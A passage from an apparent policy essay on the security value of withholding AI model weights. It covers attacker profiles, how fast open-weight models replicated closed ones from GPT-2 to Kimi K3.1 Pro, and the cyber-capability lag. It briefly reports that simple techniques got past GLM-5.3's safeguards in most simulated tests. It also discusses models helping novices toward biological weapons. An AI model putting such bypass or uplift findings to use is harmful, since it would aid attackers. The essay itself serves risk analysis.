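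Few violent groups have kept a project going for that long. Zhang cites 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, and about three-quarters of them took less than ten months to plan. States are more patient. According to Lee, North Korea reportedly picks out students talented in mathematics and science and trains them in cyberwarfare for three to five years. It could train AI engineers in a similar way, but they would have few chips to learn on.

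### Could the excluded actors do harm anyway?

Critics of withholding can accept all of this and still argue that the cost barrier mostly keeps out people who were never much of a threat. People who can't afford to train a model may also lack other things they need to cause a disaster, such as a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

Aum Shinrikyo is good evidence for this view. It had money, scientists and its own premises, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Zhang cites Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley, who identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A small group with a published model would have the same problem and far fewer resources.

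But the same case can support the opposite conclusion. If Aum lacked expertise rather than money, a model that supplies expertise would help such a group more than another $10 million would. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out does not show that the models would help. Written advice can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but the reader still has to carry it out.

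Some actors with little money also have other means. One of Zhang's sample profiles is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, several months to spare and less than $1,000. This person needs little help with basic biology, so a model would be more useful for planning the work and getting around practical obstacles. Withholding a model's weights can make a difference in this case because such a person could never replicate the model.

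The objection is weakest for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. Another of Zhang's profiles describes a gang of five with rented servers, up to $1 million and limited knowledge of its targets. A capable model may be the main thing this gang lacks, because it could supply that knowledge and carry out much of the attack.

### Are the most dangerous actors able to pay?

Another objection is that cost barriers stop only poorer actors, while the main danger may come from the major states at the top of the table. These states have the best hackers, the best laboratories and sometimes existing weapons programmes, and they can train a frontier model or try to steal one.

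This is correct for the major states. Withholding weights will not stop a government that has its own frontier developers, and other measures, such as deterrence and diplomacy, must address that danger. But the objection goes too far in assuming that every dangerous state has such developers. North Korea, for example, has the money and the hackers but lacks the chips. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Published weights would save such a state the years it might need to build a comparable model.

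States are also easier to deter than small groups. A government has territory and trade to lose, its leaders want to survive, and it can expect retaliation if others trace an attack to it. A sect that expects the end of the world may not care about those risks. The danger from an actor therefore depends on its intentions as well as its resources, and the actors with the most resources are not necessarily the most likely to use them in an attack.

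The number of capable actors affects the total risk, even if each is unlikely to cause harm. Suppose ten states and companies can build a model with some dangerous capability, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 5 percent. If a developer then publishes the weights of such a model and 2,000 smaller groups can use it, each with a tenth of that chance, the chance that at least one of the groups causes a catastrophe in a year is 63 percent. Even if each group were 200 times less likely to cause a catastrophe than one of the original ten, together they would add about as much risk as those ten. RAND makes a similar point about theft. Its scores estimate the odds that a single operation succeeds, and many attempts raise the chance that at least one does.

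The probabilities in this example are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. A small group may be thousands of times less likely than a state to succeed, in which case the number of such groups hardly matters. A catastrophe caused by a state could also be much larger than one caused by a small group. The calculation applies best to harms that a few people with one copy of a model could cause, and worst to those that need an army or a large data centre.

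It also assumes that the 2,000 groups don't already have a comparable model. If they can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, most of the 63 percent remains even if the developer doesn't publish.

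## Testing the estimate against past replications

Since 2019, other developers have matched several well-known models, and these cases are the best available check on the estimates above. Times in the table run from the original model's public release to the replication's release, and costs cover only the final training run.

| Original | Replication | Time | Cost | Who paid or helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
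| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Two Brown University graduates, August 2019 | 6 months | $50,000 | Google donated the computing |
| GPT-2 | Andrej Karpathy, July 2024 | 5.4 years | $672 | Public code and data |
| GPT-2 | nanochat, early 2026 | 7 years | $73 | Public code and data |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 2 years | $2 million | Meta |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 2.1 years | €3 million | French state, over 1,000 researchers |
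| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | $62 million | Meta |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 21 months | $5.6 million | A Chinese hedge fund |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | $294,000 on top of V3 | The same hedge fund |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | $15–40 million (rough, pretraining only) | Moonshot's investors |
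| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Unknown | Moonshot's investors |

The last three times come from Raschka, whose method is described below. The Llama figure is the 30.8 million H100-hours Meta reported, multiplied by $2 per hour.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Six months later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees, published a model of the same size. They followed OpenAI's paper, adapted another research group's code and collected a similar set of web pages. Their training run cost about as much as OpenAI's, roughly $43,000, so they did not benefit from falling prices. OpenAI published its own weights that November.

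The public waited much longer for the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3 than the price would suggest, because release depended on a developer having enough money and also wanting to publish. Hundreds of companies could have found $2 million in 2020, and a few built comparable models fairly soon but did not release the weights. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, began selling access to a model with 178 billion weights in August 2021. DeepMind trained the larger Gopher in late 2020 and announced it a year later.

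The two open models, OPT-175B and BLOOM, matched GPT-3 in size more than in usefulness. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who applied for them. Volunteers coordinated by the company Hugging Face trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. It did worse than GPT-3 on English tests, partly because its training text covered 46 languages. OpenAI had meanwhile used human feedback to make GPT-3 much better at following instructions.

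An estimate based on cost would have predicted the replication date well for GPT-2 but badly for GPT-3. Such an estimate gives the earliest date an actor could replicate a model, and the actual date can be much later.

### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Google and Anthropic matched GPT-4 with closed models within about a year. The first open-weight model to do so was Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's V3 followed five months later at less than a tenth of the cost.

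V3 allows a test of the projected fall in cost. GPT-4's final run ended in August 2022 and would have cost perhaps $80 million at rental prices. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a similar model should have cost between $1.2 million and $6.2 million by December 2024. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is near the top of that range, but V3 is a better model than the original GPT-4, scoring 133 to GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

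DeepSeek matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in only four months because it already had a strong base model and had to add only the reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis that describes DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling o1 "at 30x lower cost". OpenAI charged users $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, which is nearly the same ratio, so the 30x figure probably doesn't refer to what DeepSeek spent on replication.

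Interconnects describes DeepSeek's R1 as the work of a Chinese laboratory that switched to reasoning models unusually fast, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the result of steadily scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments. 腾讯科技 guesses that Moonshot's computing resources resemble DeepSeek's, with several thousand H100-generation chips and no large supply of Nvidia's newer 72-chip servers.

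Moonshot took longer than 95 days to build K3. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes the model to months of work on design and training methods, which Moonshot's chief executive presented at an Nvidia conference in March, before GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April. Most of the work on K3 therefore happened in parallel with OpenAI's, and withholding GPT-5.5 from the public would probably not have delayed K3 by much.

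The 64 days for K3.1 Pro also include a 12-day delay unrelated to cost. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score, but did not publish the weights until 4 November.

### How far behind open-weight models are now

Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

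The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the result:

| Model | Released | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
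| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |

By October the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so the lag is probably shorter now.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a particularly useful case because Anthropic had withheld more than the weights of Mythos Preview, giving access only to selected defenders. They used the model to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. So the defenders had a head start of four to five months. Z.ai could not have trained on Mythos Preview through public access,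 but it could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was nearly as strong and on sale from April.

#### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference arises because the average lag over time is longer than the lag at release. A model's lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had overtaken K3 in between, the lag would have risen to 195 days and averaged about 145.

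The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones on each day of the first five months of 2026. It refitted its index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months when the open-weight model's central score had to be higher.

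The measured lag depends most on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the shortest lag in its data. UK AISI put the same model five months behind on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cybersecurity.

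Sources can disagree even about a single pair of models. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B is measured from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which implies that Llama had matched it. SemiAnalysis, using an average of four benchmarks from that period, finds that open-weight models matched GPT-4o only in December, when V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

#### Why benchmarks may flatter followers

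Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions and train on similar ones, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

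Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Yet K3 never gained control of the target in the governments' ExploitBench tests. K3.1 Pro's results are similarly uneven. According to figures from Moonshot that Franzen collected, it beats GPT-6 Astra on long programming projects, by 51.7 percent to 42.5 percent, but loses on scientific computing, by 38.1 percent to 68.1 percent.

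Some errors go the other way. UK AISI did not tune its test software to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The public comparisons leave out closed models that only their developers can test, so the true gap is longer than those comparisons show.

### Who replicates first, and who does it cheaply

The first replications have mostly come from large companies, well-funded start-ups or public institutions. GPT-2 is only a partial exception, since Google paid for the computing used to replicate it. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in 2020 to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result, is a better test. Using donated chips, it had built a model with 20 billion weights by February 2022, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Meta published OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3's size, three months later.

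Public institutions have since fallen behind. Every open-weight model that has matched a frontier model since BLOOM came from a company. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the weights, data and training code, but it has not matched a frontier model.

Small groups replicated GPT-2 cheaply years after its release, and the same seems to be true of later models. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would cost $500,000 at the prices given earlier, even with the methods of 2020. A small company could pay that now, six years later. For GPT-4, the closest case is probably Olmo 3, which the non-profit institute Ai2 published in November 2025, 32 months after GPT-4. It has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or $1.8 million. It is much better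 than the original GPT-4 at mathematics, though a model of its size probably knows fewer facts. Ai2 is small compared with Meta, but it is not otherwise a small actor.

Small groups still wait years before they can train an equivalent of a frontier model from scratch, but they can copy a narrow skill within months if somebody publishes a suitable base model. In January 2025, less than five months after o1-preview, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1, a reasoning model that beat o1-preview on competition mathematics but did not match it more broadly. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it on 1,000 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini, so Alibaba and Google had paid for nearly everything.

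### Gaps in the evidence

Outsiders can't count the replications that developers keep secret. Gopher went unannounced for a year, and a government laboratory might never announce its model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models, and this applies to followers as well as leaders. GPT-4 finished training seven months before its release, so the gap between GPT-4 and the release of Llama 3.1 is 16 months counted from GPT-4's release but 23 months counted from the end of its training.

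The table also omits failures, which developers rarely publicise, and capabilities that nobody has matched yet. Suppose followers match five capabilities after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months and have still not matched a sixth after 12. The average lag for the five is 5 months, but including the sixth raises it to at least about 6.2. Some capabilities may be unmatched only because nobody has tried to replicate them. A company has little commercial reason to copy a model's skill at designing pathogens, for example, so a long lag there would not prove that replication is expensive.

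Few of these cases show what an isolated developer could do. Gokaslan and Cohen had OpenAI's paper, Meta had a detailed description of GPT-3, and several recent followers are accused of distillation. A leader that published nothing and sold no access might keep its advantage for longer. But GLM-5.3 suggests that restricting access to one model is not enough to preserve that advantage when a competitor sells a similar one.

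### What earlier forecasts got wrong

In June 2023 an Indian investor asked Sam Altman whether a small team with $10 million could build a substantial AI model. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". Eighteen months later, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost just over half that amount. Altman had underestimated how many organisations would be able to compete, but he was still roughly right about the small team, because DeepSeek also had a hedge fund's chips, a large staff and years of earlier research.

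Forecasts of billion-dollar training runs made it easy to overestimate the barriers to replication, because they gave the cost of building a leading model and not the falling cost of matching it later. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects), Lambert finds it surprising that the closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more compute their developers have. In May 2026, Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 a few weeks later and estimated a lag of four to seven months, which is down from six to ten for most of 2025 and overlaps only the low end of Amodei's range.

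Predictions of instant diffusion have done no better. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models. He cited hobbyists who were cheaply adapting Meta's leaked LLaMA into chatbots that seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. But the adapted models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. Two months later, Meta's much stronger Llama 2 scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's scale, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model matched GPT-4 for another year.

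Uren (2026) wrote in Lawfare in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos Preview moot. At the time, CAISI rated the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, as "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 made his claim much more plausible in August, so he was about two months early, which is a short time in a policy debate but long enough to be useful to people fixing software.

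Extrapolating a trend can also mislead. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on one index and found that the gap would shrink to zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin also showed that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.
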